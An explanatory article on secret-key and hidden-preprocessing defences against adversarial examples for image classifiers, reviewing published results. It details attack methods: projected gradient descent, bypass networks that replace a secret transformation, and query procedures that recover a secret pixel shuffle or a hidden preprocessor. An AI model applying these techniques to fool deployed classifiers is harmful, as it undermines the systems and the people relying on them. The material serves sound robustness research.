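# Secret-transformation defences against adversarial examples, and why secrecy fails against an attacker who can query the model

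## What are adversarial examples, and what may a defender keep secret?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most research on them concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) gives the example of a cat photograph that a neural network labels "tabby" with 47.96% confidence. After a small amount of noise is added, the network labels it "mosquito net" with 99.99% confidence.

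In a secret-transformation defence, the defender alters every input before the classifier processes it, for instance by cropping, compressing or scrambling the image, and keeps the details private. Some defenders instead train the model to respond in a special way to a hidden pattern, called a trigger. The secret is meant to prevent an attacker from working out which small change would cause an error. But attackers can usually submit images to the finished system and see its answers, and much of the argument over these defences is about whether the secret can be kept from an attacker who does this.

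Let f be the classifier, t the secret transformation and g the defended model, meaning the whole system that users query. Usually g(x) = f(t(x)), so the system transforms an input x before classifying it.

### The definition and the distance bound

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the effect in deep neural networks, which have many layers. They searched for hardly perceptible changes to an image that would maximise the network's prediction error, and the changes they found made the network mislabel the image. More surprisingly, the same change could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data.

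For the formal definition, take an image x with correct label y, a measure of distance D and a small number ε. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example for f if

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

This is the untargeted version, where any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class c beforehand and needs f(x′) = c. Without the bound, an attacker could count swapping the cat for a picture of a dog as a success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the assumption behind the bound: changes this small leave the true class alone, so they should not change the classifier's label either.

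The usual distance for images is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. A digital colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so a typical bound of 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by at most eight of the original steps. A red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all the numbers at once. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. Each number has 17 possible values (fewer near 0 and 255), so one photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a figure with about 3,780 digits.

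*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public league table of defences, sets the bound at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. It ranks defences by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly without an attack. Nobody can check every permitted change, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a poor attack makes a defence look better than it is. Carlini and colleagues write that other researchers quickly found most published defences had been tested incorrectly or incompletely.

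Real attackers need not stay within an ℓ∞ bound, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the bounded setting is highly limited. They argue for using it anyway because a classifier that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too.

Making a classifier robust in this sense still lowers its accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles figures for 98 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench table, all produced by adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples. Their mean robust accuracy at 8/255 is 53.44%. The most robust model reaches 75.28%, so it still fails on about one attacked image in four. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, nearly six points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifier. A defence that relied only on secrecy and left clean accuracy intact would therefore be attractive if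 it worked.

### How a gradient attack works

Searching 17³⁰⁷² images at random is hopeless, so attackers use calculus. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its internal weights to lower a loss function L, which is low when the network gives the correct label high confidence and high when it does not. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the benchmark attack. It goes like this:

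1. Start from a random image within the permitted distance of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells the attacker, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every number by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a number has strayed beyond the bound, pull it back to the edge. This is the "projection".
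5. Repeat from step 2.

In the notation of Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, each round computes

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))),

where α is the step size, ∇L the gradient and Proj the pulling back. Only the sign of the gradient counts, because under an ℓ∞ bound every number has the same allowance and the attacker gains most by spending all of it.

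Mądry and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8 and steps of 2. Suppose a red value is 120 in the original and 117 at the random start, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The value goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, and then to 129, which the projection cuts to 128. Many small steps have an advantage over one large step because the value can change direction if the gradient changes sign along the way. The accuracy of their own adversarially trained network was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% after a single full-sized step, 50.0% after seven small steps and 45.8% after twenty. Ordinary networks do far worse. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one step with a much wider bound of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

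### What the attacker can see

An attacker needs the network itself to compute the gradient exactly. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and its weights. A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the answers. Tests usually assume a white-box attacker because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with partial knowledge, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

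One option for an attacker without the weights is the transfer attack, which exploits the transferability that Szegedy and colleagues noticed. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs PGD on it, and submits the resulting images to the real target. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) reviews work suggesting that related architectures tend to have similar adversarial perturbations, and Mądry and colleagues' figures show how much the choice of substitute matters. Seven-step PGD on the target network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. When they ran the same attack on a separate copy trained in the same way, the target's accuracy was 64.2%, and when they used a copy trained only on ordinary images, it was 86.0%. Carlini and colleagues accordingly advise testers to choose a substitute as similar to the defended model as possible.

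The other routes use the target's answers. A score query returns a number for every class. The attacker can estimate one component of the gradient, without seeing inside the model, by slightly increasing one pixel value and measuring the change in the score for "tabby". Estimating the full gradient this way for a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries, one for the unchanged image and one for each pixel value, though practical methods use fewer by changing many values at once. A label query returns only the winning class. The attacker can then start with an image that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original, keeping only changes that preserve the wrong label.

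An attacker can use queries instead of gradients, but the attack is slower. Carlini and colleagues report that, at a bound of 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, while black-box attacks of more than 100,000 queries were not unusual in 2019. Attacks that query only for labels are the slowest, but a defender is less likely to block them by accident because they don't use the gradients or scores that a defence may distort or hide.

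Under a secret-transformation defence, the attacker knows less than in the white-box setting and more than in the black-box setting. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, call their version a gray-box scenario. Their attacker knows the architecture, has the training data and can observe the output for every input, but lacks the secret component. PGD needs the gradient of f(t(x)), which depends on the secret transformation t, so an attacker who differentiates f alone gets the gradient of a different function from the one deployed.

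### Secret algorithms and secret keys

To judge whether it is fair to assume that the attacker lacks t, we can use an old principle from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. The modern form of this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The key is a secret value, such as a long random number, that determines which of many possible encryptions the parties are using.

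Many people handle a widely used system, so its design leaks through captured equipment, bribed staff or plain inspection. Redesigning the system after each leak is slow, but replacing a key takes almost no effort.

The same distinction applies to secret-transformation defences. Suppose a company shrinks and compresses every uploaded photograph before classifying it and relies on outsiders not knowing this. Its secret is an algorithm, and if an employee reveals it, the protection ends and the company has to invent a different pipeline. Now suppose the company publishes its method, which is to rearrange the pixels in an order set by a random number, and hides only the number. Its secret is now a key, and the set of all numbers it might have chosen is the key space. Taran and colleagues designed their defence this second way and cite Kerckhoffs as the reason. Carlini and colleagues accept only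 this kind of secret, because they consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence algorithm stays secret, even against a black-box attacker.

### Two conditions on a legitimate secret

Hiding only a value, rather than a method, is not enough, because some values are easy to find out. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask defenders to justify any secret they keep, and say that a legitimate secret should generally meet at least two conditions. It should be easy to replace, with an efficient way to generate a new secret if the old one leaks. It should also be nonextractable, meaning that an attacker who can query the system should be unable to learn anything about the secret.

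Taken literally, "any information" in the second condition would rule out every key that affects the answers, because any input on which two keys give different answers helps to tell them apart. Ciphers would fail this standard too, since an encrypted message depends on its key. Cryptographers usually require only that no attacker with realistic computing power can learn anything useful from that dependence. This seems the sensible reading here too, though Carlini and colleagues do not spell it out.

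Their example of a bad secret is a single fixed random vector that the defender adds to the network's output after each classification. Suppose there are three classes, the network's scores for an image are (2.0, 0.5, −1.0), and the secret vector is (0.3, −1.2, 0.7). The attacker submits the image and receives (2.3, −0.7, −0.3). If the attacker knows the original scores, perhaps from a copy of the undefended network, subtracting them from the received scores gives the secret, which is the same for every later query. The vector easily meets the first condition, since the defender can draw a new one instantly, but this helps little because the attacker can extract the new vector the same way.

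Even an attacker with no copy of the network gets past this defence. Subtract the answers to two different queries and the vector cancels:

g(x₁) − g(x₂) = (f(x₁) + v) − (f(x₂) + v) = f(x₁) − f(x₂).

An attack by score queries works from exactly such differences, so it can proceed as though v were not there.

By contrast, they accept that the defender may keep secret any randomness drawn afresh at the moment of classification. If the defender in the example used a new random vector for each query, subtraction would still reveal the vector behind one answer, but the next answer would use a different one. The attacker may know the distribution from which the vectors are drawn, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, and still cannot predict the next vector.

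Such a defence can pass the test and still be weak. If the random vectors average to zero, an attacker can submit the same image 100 times and average the results, which shrinks the noise tenfold. Tramèr and colleagues describe a similar method for gradient attacks, called expectation over transformation, in which the attacker computes the gradient under several random draws and follows the average. Carlini and colleagues warn that even an exponentially large space of random choices may not make attacks exponentially harder, because an image that fools the model under a moderate number of draws often fools it under the rest.

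A hidden image transformation is not much like either case. The defender fixes it in advance and often trains the network to suit it, so unlike fresh randomness, it stays the same between queries. It also acts on the input, before a complicated network, so an attacker cannot undo it with a single subtraction. AprilPyone and Kiya, whose keyed defence scrambles blocks of pixels, cite both conditions and say that their key meets them, because the owner can replace it by retraining the model and nobody can extract it from the training data or the model. But they also assume that the attacker never obtains the model's output under the correct key, and the second condition is about that output. Taran and colleagues do give their attacker this access. It remains to be seen whether a hidden transformation can meet the two conditions once the attacker can freely query the defended model. It is also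 unclear whether meeting them would make the classifier robust, or would only keep the key safe while the attacker finds adversarial examples without it.

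## How do secret-transformation defences work, and what was claimed for them?

Taran and colleagues argued that attackers could get round existing defences because they usually knew as much as the defender, or could easily learn the rest. To give the defender an information advantage, they proposed putting a transformation with a secret key in front of the classifier and training the classifier on the transformed images. Without the key, an attacker cannot compute the gradient that PGD needs.

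### Requirements for the keyed block

Taran and colleagues mainly require that the transformation not depend on the training data. If the defender had learned it from a set of images, an attacker with the same images could learn it too. They also prefer, but do not require, a transformation with no usable gradient. Nobody outside the system may see the transformed images, because an attacker who could compare images before and after the transformation could work out the key or train a differentiable network to imitate it. They therefore assume that the classifier runs on a protected server or a special chip.

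Taran and colleagues also want the key to contain at least as much randomness as the input. This resembles the one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break if the key is random, at least as long as the message, and never reused. They say the defender should never reuse a key, but they mean that each classifier should have its own, for example one for each self-driving car. Each car still applies the same transformation to every image, so it reuses its key in a way that a one-time pad does not allow.

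Their experiments used a very simple block, a secret random reordering of all 784 pixels in an image. They tested it on the first 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, the MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They attacked with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single full-sized gradient step, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network and has no fixed bound. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attacks raised the error from 1% to about 100% for an ordinary network, but only from 3% to between 8.6% and 14.5% for the network with shuffled inputs. The single-step attack, whose size they don't state, produced errors of 92.1% on the ordinary network and 18.0% on the one with shuffled inputs. The defence was weaker against that attack on Fashion-MNIST, where the error was 27.5%, compared with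 60.6% for the ordinary network.

Taran and colleagues allowed their attacker to see the classifier's answer to any input, but none of these attacks used the answers. They left gradient-free attacks to future work.

### Scrambling an image in blocks

Shuffling all the pixels in an image works badly on anything more complicated than small greyscale pictures, because image classifiers rely on patterns in neighbouring pixels and a full shuffle separates them. When AprilPyone and Kiya tried it on colour photographs, accuracy on clean images was 65.16% for CIFAR-10 and 9.99% for ImageNet.

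The defence came from a kind of image encryption that hides what a picture shows but leaves it usable by ordinary software. Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*, trace it to schemes for sharing photographs through a social network that the user does not trust. The user scrambles each picture block by block, and the network can still compress it as a JPEG. A machine-learning model can also learn from the scrambled pictures, and the defence uses this property to tie a model to a key rather than to hide the pictures.

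The method has four steps:

1. Cut the image into square blocks of M by M pixels. With M = 4, a CIFAR-10 image gives 64 blocks.
2. Write each block out as a list of numbers. Sixteen pixels with three colours each give 48.
3. Apply a keyed operation to the list, the same one for every block.
4. Fold each list back into a block and return it to its original place.

The blocks stay in place, so the picture keeps its coarse layout. The defender trains the network on transformed images and transforms every incoming image with the same key.

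AprilPyone and Kiya offer three choices for step 3. In pixel shuffling, the key determines a random order for the 48 numbers, so a red value from one corner of the block may become a blue value in another. In bit flipping, the key selects 24 of the 48 positions, and each value v there becomes 255 − v, so 120 becomes 135. In FFX encryption, the key also selects 24 positions, but a cipher replaces each value there, from 0 to 255, with a number from 0 to 999. For example, 120 might become 731 and 121 might become 46. The method then rescales the results to run from 0 to 1.

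A little algebra shows what shuffling can and cannot do. Write the shuffle of the whole image as a matrix P, so that g(x) = f(Px). If the attacker adds a change δ, the classifier receives

P(x + δ) = Px + Pδ, where ‖Pδ‖∞ = ‖δ‖∞,

because reordering a list does not alter its largest entry. Every adversarial example for f within 8/255 of Px therefore corresponds to one for g within 8/255 of x. Shuffling removes none of them. It only puts the gradient's components in an order that the attacker doesn't know. The same holds for bit flipping, since 255 − v moves exactly as far as v, in the opposite direction. FFX encryption does not preserve distances in this way, because neighbouring values can end up far apart.

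Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that the defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. AprilPyone and Kiya accept a version of this description in the published form of their paper, where they call their method a "hard-obfuscating defense". They also report that their white-box and black-box attacks succeed 100% of the time when the attacker has the correct key, so all of the protection against these attacks came from keeping the key secret.

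### The claimed results and the attacker in the tests

Against attackers without the key, the results looked far better than anything adversarial training had achieved. The table gives the figures for 4 by 4 blocks and an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. The attacks are PGD with 50 steps and SPSA, which estimates the gradient from queries. The attack success rates come from 1,000 images that each defended model had classified correctly.

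| Data and model | Clean accuracy (%) | SPSA success (%) | PGD success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 95.45 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel shuffling | 91.84 | 3.00 | 3.30 |
| CIFAR-10, bit flipping | 93.41 | 4.29 | 4.64 |
| CIFAR-10, FFX encryption | 92.30 | 2.45 | 1.96 |
| ImageNet, no defence | 73.70 | 99.60 | 100.00 |
| ImageNet, pixel shuffling | 72.41 | 6.26 | 5.69 |
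| ImageNet, bit flipping | 72.63 | 6.16 | 6.56 |
| ImageNet, FFX encryption | 72.18 | 5.77 | 3.77 |

On the full CIFAR-10 test set, the network with FFX encryption kept 91.48% accuracy under PGD. The adversarially trained network that AprilPyone and Kiya used for comparison kept 46.44%.

These figures depend on what the attacker was allowed to do. In the white-box tests, the attacker had the network's weights and the full algorithm, but ran PGD through the transformation with a wrong key. In the black-box tests, the attacker could query the network as often as SPSA required, but only on images transformed with an incorrectly guessed key K′. The attacker therefore saw the outputs of f(t(x, K′)), never those of the defended model g that ordinary users would query.

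In the published version, AprilPyone and Kiya explain this by describing two kinds of deployment. The provider may hold the key, as in a self-driving car, or each user may have to supply it with the image, as in an online image-recognition service. They concede that black-box attacks are possible when the provider holds the key, because the attacker then gets correct answers, and they suggest using an ensemble of models with different keys in that case. Their black-box tests cover only the deployment where users supply the key. But that kind of service has to give its customers the key, so a customer who attacks the model already has it.

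They did test several ways of getting around a missing key on CIFAR-10. Averaging the gradient over 30 guessed keys succeeded less than 2% of the time against shuffling and flipping, and about 5% of the time against FFX encryption. Adversarial examples from a substitute model, trained with the attacker's own key, succeeded at most 6.41% of the time. They also let an attacker guess up to 20,000 keys at random. In one version, the attacker stopped at the first key that gave the right label for a single image. This test is weak because, with only ten classes, a useless key will often pass by luck. In a stricter version, the attacker judged each key by its accuracy over a batch of images but did little better, with success rates below 5%.

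### How much protection does a large key space give?

Nobody could try every key. AprilPyone and Kiya count the keys for pixel shuffling as p!, where p is the number of values in a block. For a 4 by 4 block with three colours, this is

48! ≈ 1.24 × 10⁶¹ ≈ 2²⁰³.

A machine that tried a trillion orders a second would need about 4 × 10⁴¹ years to try them all. The number of orders that can occur may be smaller, because the key is a seed from which a random number generator produces the order. A 64-bit seed, a common size, can produce at most 2⁶⁴ orders. Trying that many is still infeasible for an attacker who must run a neural network to test each guess.

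But the size of the key space rules out only exhaustive guessing. For bit flipping, the key selects 24 positions out of 48, which gives

48! / (24! × 24!) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 2⁴⁵

keys. AprilPyone and Kiya also tested an attacker who has the weights and improves a guess step by step. The attacker starts with a random selection, tries exchanging two of its entries, and keeps the exchange if the network becomes more accurate on a batch of 128 images. There are 1,128 pairs to try and the search makes ten rounds, so it needs at most 11,280 trials. With the resulting key, PGD succeeded on 77.76% of images.

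This works because a partly correct key makes the network partly accurate, so the attacker can tell when a guess is closer to the correct key. With a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit produces gibberish, so the attacker can't tell that the guess was close. The same search failed against pixel shuffling (3.70%) and FFX encryption (3.27%). FFX encryption has exactly as many position keys as bit flipping, so the number of keys cannot explain the difference.

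Bit flipping with 16 by 16 blocks has about 2⁷⁶³ keys, far more than with 4 by 4 blocks. Yet PGD using a wrong key succeeded on 98.98% of images, compared with 4.64% for the smaller blocks.

AprilPyone and Kiya reply that the step-by-step search is possible only if the attacker has the weights. That is true, but their own white-box setting assumes that the attacker has them.

### Re-encoding the image with a small network

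A more complicated transformation than a shuffle might be harder to get around. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) tried one in a defence they call LINAC. It uses an implicit neural representation, which is a small neural network that stores one picture. The network takes a pixel's position as input and returns its colour, so its weights, once trained, encode the picture.

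LINAC handles a CIFAR-10 image as follows:

1. The key, a 64-bit integer, seeds a random number generator. The generator sets the initial weights of a small network with five hidden layers of 256 units, and the order in which the network will see the pixels.
2. The defender trains this network on the incoming image x, with ten passes over its 1,024 pixels in batches of 32. The training minimises Σₚ ‖Φ(p) − x(p)‖², where Φ(p) is the network's colour for position p and x(p) is the true colour.
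3. The defender ignores the colours and instead records the activity of the 256 units in a middle layer at every pixel position.
4. The main classifier receives these 32 × 32 × 256 numbers in place of the image.

Every image gets its own small network, but all the networks start from the same weights, so their recorded activities can be compared between images. A different key gives different starting weights. The network can then reproduce much the same picture through quite different internal activity, which is of little use to a classifier trained under the first key.

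In Rusu and colleagues' tests, the attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and the weights of the main classifier, but not the key. In these tests too, the attacker cannot query the defended model with new images.

Rusu and colleagues first tried to guess the key, without success. They tested 100,000 random keys on 100 images each, and accuracy averaged around 30% and reached 57% at best, compared with a clean accuracy of 93.08% with the right key. They then made adversarial examples on other models and used them against the defended one. The table shows the defended model's accuracy under an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, counting an image as correct only if every attack in that row failed.

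| Source of the adversarial examples | Remaining accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| An undefended classifier | 81.91 |
| Ten LINAC models with guessed keys | 75.64 |
| A classifier adversarially trained for ℓ∞ changes | 54.97 |
| Ten models that use the small network's reconstructed picture | 51.17 |
| A classifier adversarially trained for ℓ2 changes | 39.20 |
| All 23 models above together | 37.04 |
| A "bypass" of the transformation | 35.32 |

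(The ℓ2 norm measures a change by its ordinary straight-line length. Under an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, the defence did better, with 61.23% accuracy against the bypass attack.)

The key stayed secret in every row, but the apparent robustness fell by more than half as the attacker applied more effort and ingenuity. The final figure is well below the 53% average for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at the same bound and, like any such figure, is only an upper limit. Rusu and colleagues claim only that LINAC hinders attacks, not that the classifier is robust.

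The bypass attack deserves a closer look because it needs neither the key nor any queries. The attacker keeps the stolen classifier f fixed and trains a small replacement h for the secret transformation, choosing h to minimise

E[L(f(h(x)), y)],

the average classification loss over the training images. In other words, the attacker does not try to copy t, and looks for any h that makes f give the right labels. PGD on f(h(x)) is then straightforward. For LINAC, a single convolutional layer was enough. The resulting classifier had 95.35% accuracy on clean images, higher than the real system, and 0% under PGD. The main classifier evidently has no robustness of its own, and whatever protection remained came from the transformation.

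Rusu and colleagues also used the bypass attack on their own implementation of AprilPyone and Kiya's pixel shuffling with 4 by 4 blocks. Accuracy fell from about 97% on clean images to 0% under attack with a perturbation size of 8/255. The attacker never searched for the secret pixel order, so the 2²⁰³ possible orders gave no protection.

Taran and colleagues considered a bypass in 2018 and argued that an attacker could not train one without seeing the transformed images. The attack shows that the classifier's weights and ordinary labelled images are enough. However, Taran and colleagues assumed an attacker without the weights, so this attack does not work on a classifier that stays on protected hardware.

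### One key for each device

The designers of the block-wise method later returned to it with a different aim: to give every phone or car its own key, so that someone who reverse-engineers one device cannot use the resulting adversarial examples against the others (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023, *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*). Training a separate network from scratch for each key would be impractical, so they adapt a large image model that others have already trained to work on pixel-shuffled images.

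Their best version, with 4 by 4 blocks, reaches 83.40% clean accuracy on ImageNet. This is about 11 points above AprilPyone and Kiya's result for shuffling, but the larger network explains the gain, since the unprotected model scores about 85%. MaungMaung and colleagues tested the defence with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, under an ℓ∞ bound given as 4/225, presumably a slip for 4/255. The attacker used either the public pre-trained model or a copy adapted with a guessed key. They report that the fully adapted models withstood the guessed-key attacks, and that examples made on the public model were also ineffective.

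Both attacks are transfer attacks, which fits the aim of stopping one compromised device from endangering the rest. They provide little evidence about the security of the compromised device itself. Its owner has a working classifier with the correct key inside, and can query it as often as they like.

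## How can queries reveal a hidden transformation?

An attacker who queries a keyed classifier sees only its answers, not the transformed image, but can use those answers to measure the transformation's effects. If the transformation discards part of the input, changes to that part don't affect the answer. For example, if a system crops every photograph to its centre, nothing drawn in the margin can alter the label. Attackers used this lack of effect to find the secret mask in AI-Guardian, a defence with a hidden trigger. A transformation that discards nothing still determines where each pixel ends up, and therefore how strongly each pixel affects the answer.

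### A shuffle recovered in five queries

Suppose a classifier works on images of four pixels and returns the score

f(z) = 0.9z₁ − 0.4z₂ + 0.2z₃ + 0.7z₄ + 0.1.

The attacker knows this formula. The defender rearranges the pixels in a secret order before scoring them. The attacker submits an all-black image, and then four images with a single white pixel each:

| Image submitted | Score returned | Change from the black image | Position with that weight |
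|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.1 | – | – |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | −0.3 | −0.4 | 2 |

Each change matches exactly one weight, so the secret order must move pixels 1, 2, 3 and 4 to positions 3, 1, 4 and 2. If two weights were equal, the attacker could not tell those two positions apart, but swapping them would not change any score.

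Guessing would also work here, since four pixels have only 24 possible orders. But n pixel values have n! possible orders, and the attack needs only n + 1 queries. For a linear scorer on CIFAR-10 images, with all 3,072 numbers shuffled, 3,073 queries would be enough. In the four-pixel example, the attacker could use one query instead of five if the scores have three decimal places, because an image with pixel values 255, 25, 3 and 0 gives a different score for each of the 24 orders.

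### Nonlinear models and bare labels

In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on all the others, so an attacker has no fixed list of weights to match. If they have stolen the network f, they can get around this by starting from images that the secret transformation leaves unchanged.

Take the block-wise shuffle of AprilPyone and Kiya, which applies one secret order to the 48 numbers in every 4 by 4 block. Let m be a mosaic of flat grey squares, one for each block. All 48 numbers within a square are equal, so shuffling them does nothing, whatever the key. Now let eᵢ be the pattern with a 1 in the i-th place of every block and 0 elsewhere. If the attacker adds δ times this pattern, and the key sends place i to place π(i), then

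t(m + δeᵢ) = m + δeⱼ, where j = π(i).

The attacker can compute f(m + δeⱼ) for all 48 possible values of j without any queries. The score returned by a single query should then match one of these values, which gives π(i). If the scores are precise enough to tell the candidates apart, 48 queries recover a key from about 10⁶¹ possibilities. This result is calculated, not tested by experiment, and the attack requires both the network's weights and query access to the defended model. AprilPyone and Kiya did not test an attacker who has both and lacks only the key.

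If the system returns only labels, most small changes to an image don't affect the output, so the attacker has to work near a decision boundary, where a tiny change switches the label. Each query then reveals only which side of the boundary an image is on. In the mosaic attack, a well-chosen label query could at best halve the list of 48 places, so finding each place would take about six queries, and finding the whole key would take just under 300.

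An attacker who doesn't have the network's weights can't predict its answers and compare the predictions with the actual answers, so needs a test that assumes no knowledge of the network.

### How an unknown preprocessor slows an attack

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini devised such a test in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2023), while studying ordinary services rather than secret-transformation defences. Most image classifiers work only on images of one size, so the services that run them resize or crop uploads, and an outsider may not know how.

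Their first finding is encouraging for defenders. They ran label-query attacks on an ImageNet classifier, with 5,000 queries for each of 1,000 images, and measured the average ℓ2 length of the change that fooled it. The average was 3.7 for the bare classifier and 28.5, more than seven times as large, when the system first shrank each image from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224.

This comparison somewhat overstates the protection the preprocessor gives. The figure of 28.5 comes from the HopSkipJump attack at its default step size. With the best step size tested, the distance fell to 16.5, still above the 3.6 for the bare classifier. In tests of another attack, even with up to 50,000 queries, the distance levelled off after about 10,000 and stayed above what an attacker who knew the preprocessor could achieve.

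The remaining gap is almost exactly what wasted effort would produce. The resizing method in this test, nearest-neighbour interpolation, keeps about one pixel in 21 and discards the rest. An attacker who doesn't know this spreads the changes over the whole image. If the changes to the retained pixels have length 3.6, the whole change has length

3.6 × √(1024² / 224²) ≈ 16.5.

Sitawarin and colleagues make the same calculation for cropping. Cropping an image from 256 to 224 pixels should add about 14% to the distance, and they measured increases between 8% and 16%.

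### Guess and check

The changes that a preprocessor ignores slow down an uninformed attacker, but they also identify the preprocessor. The procedure uses only labels and ordinary image files:

1. Find two images that the system labels differently. Build a third by taking each pixel at random from one or the other, query its label, and let it replace whichever of the two has the same label. Each round roughly halves the number of pixels in which the pair differs. Then average the two images repeatedly in the same way, until they differ in one pixel by 1/255. This takes about 40 queries and gives an "unstable pair", u₀ and u₁. The two images are nearly identical but have different labels, and a small random change will probably put both on the same side of the boundary.
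2. Guess a preprocessor t̃, for instance bilinear resizing to 224 by 224 pixels.
3. Alter u₀ and u₁ in ways that t̃ would erase. This step needs no queries. The attacker raises or lowers a random pixel by 1/255, keeps the change if t̃ still gives the same output, and repeats this until the image has changed substantially. The results are u₀′ and u₁′, with t̃(u₀′) = t̃(u₀) and t̃(u₁′) = t̃(u₁).
4. Submit both altered images. If the guess is right, the real preprocessor erases the alterations too, and both labels must stay the same. If it is wrong, some of the alteration will usually reach the classifier, and at least one label will probably change.
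5. Reject the guess if either label changes. Otherwise repeat steps 3 and 4 with new alterations, and accept the guess once the probability of a coincidence is below 1%.

If each round exposes a wrong guess half the time, for example, seven rounds are enough, since (1/2)⁷ is about 0.8%.

Cropping needs a slightly different method because the labels can stay the same even when the guess is wrong. If the system keeps the central 224 pixels and the attacker guesses 240, the attacker alters only pixels outside the central 240. The system discards all of these, so the labels don't change. The attacker can find the correct size by binary search, guessing a smaller crop when the labels stay the same and a larger one when they change.

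Sitawarin and colleagues tried the procedure on models that the company Hugging Face hosts and makes available through a public interface. They drew ten ImageNet classifiers at random for each experiment.

| What the attacker had to identify | Queries (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Size of a centre crop | 52.0 ± 1.3 |
| JPEG quality, from 50 to 100 | 70.0 ± 22.8 |
| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 ± 543 |
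| Resizing to one of seven common sizes | 48.7 ± 6.8 |

Resizing also requires an interpolation method, the rule for computing new pixels from old ones. The attacker considered bilinear and bicubic interpolation for each of the seven common sizes, which gave 14 candidates. The attacker needs to identify the preprocessing only once and can then use the result for every later adversarial example. If the system applies several preprocessors in a row, the attacker can identify them one at a time, treating the later ones as part of the unknown classifier.

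These were real hosted systems, but their operators weren't trying to hide the preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues chose Hugging Face because most of its models list their preprocessing publicly, which let them check whether they had inferred it correctly.

### Two attacks that use the recovered preprocessor

For cropping and resizing, the attacker can avoid the preprocessor, because resizing a 224-pixel image to 224 pixels does nothing. In Sitawarin and colleagues' Bypassing Attack, the attacker shrinks the photograph first and runs any label-query attack on the small version. The attacker then finds a full-sized image that shrinks to exactly the small adversarial one while staying as close as possible to the original photograph.

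After cropping, this only means putting the original margins back. For resizing, there is a formula. The common resizing methods compute each new pixel either by copying an old one or as a weighted average of several, so resizing multiplies the image by a matrix M. If x is the original photograph, s = Mx the small version and s′ the small adversarial image, the closest full-sized solution is

x′ = x + M⁺(s′ − s).

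M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which equals Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹ when the rows of M are independent. Many full-sized changes shrink to the same small change, and M⁺ gives the shortest of them.

Suppose the system averages two pixels into one, so that M = (½ ½) and M⁺ is a column of two 1s. To raise the output pixel by 0.1, the attacker raises both original pixels by 0.1, a change of length 0.14. Raising only one of them by 0.2 would have the same effect, but that change has length 0.2. With nearest-neighbour interpolation that keeps the first pixel, M = (1 0), and the attacker raises only that pixel by 0.1. The formula can give pixel values that are fractional or outside the range 0 to 255, so the attacker may still have to round the result.

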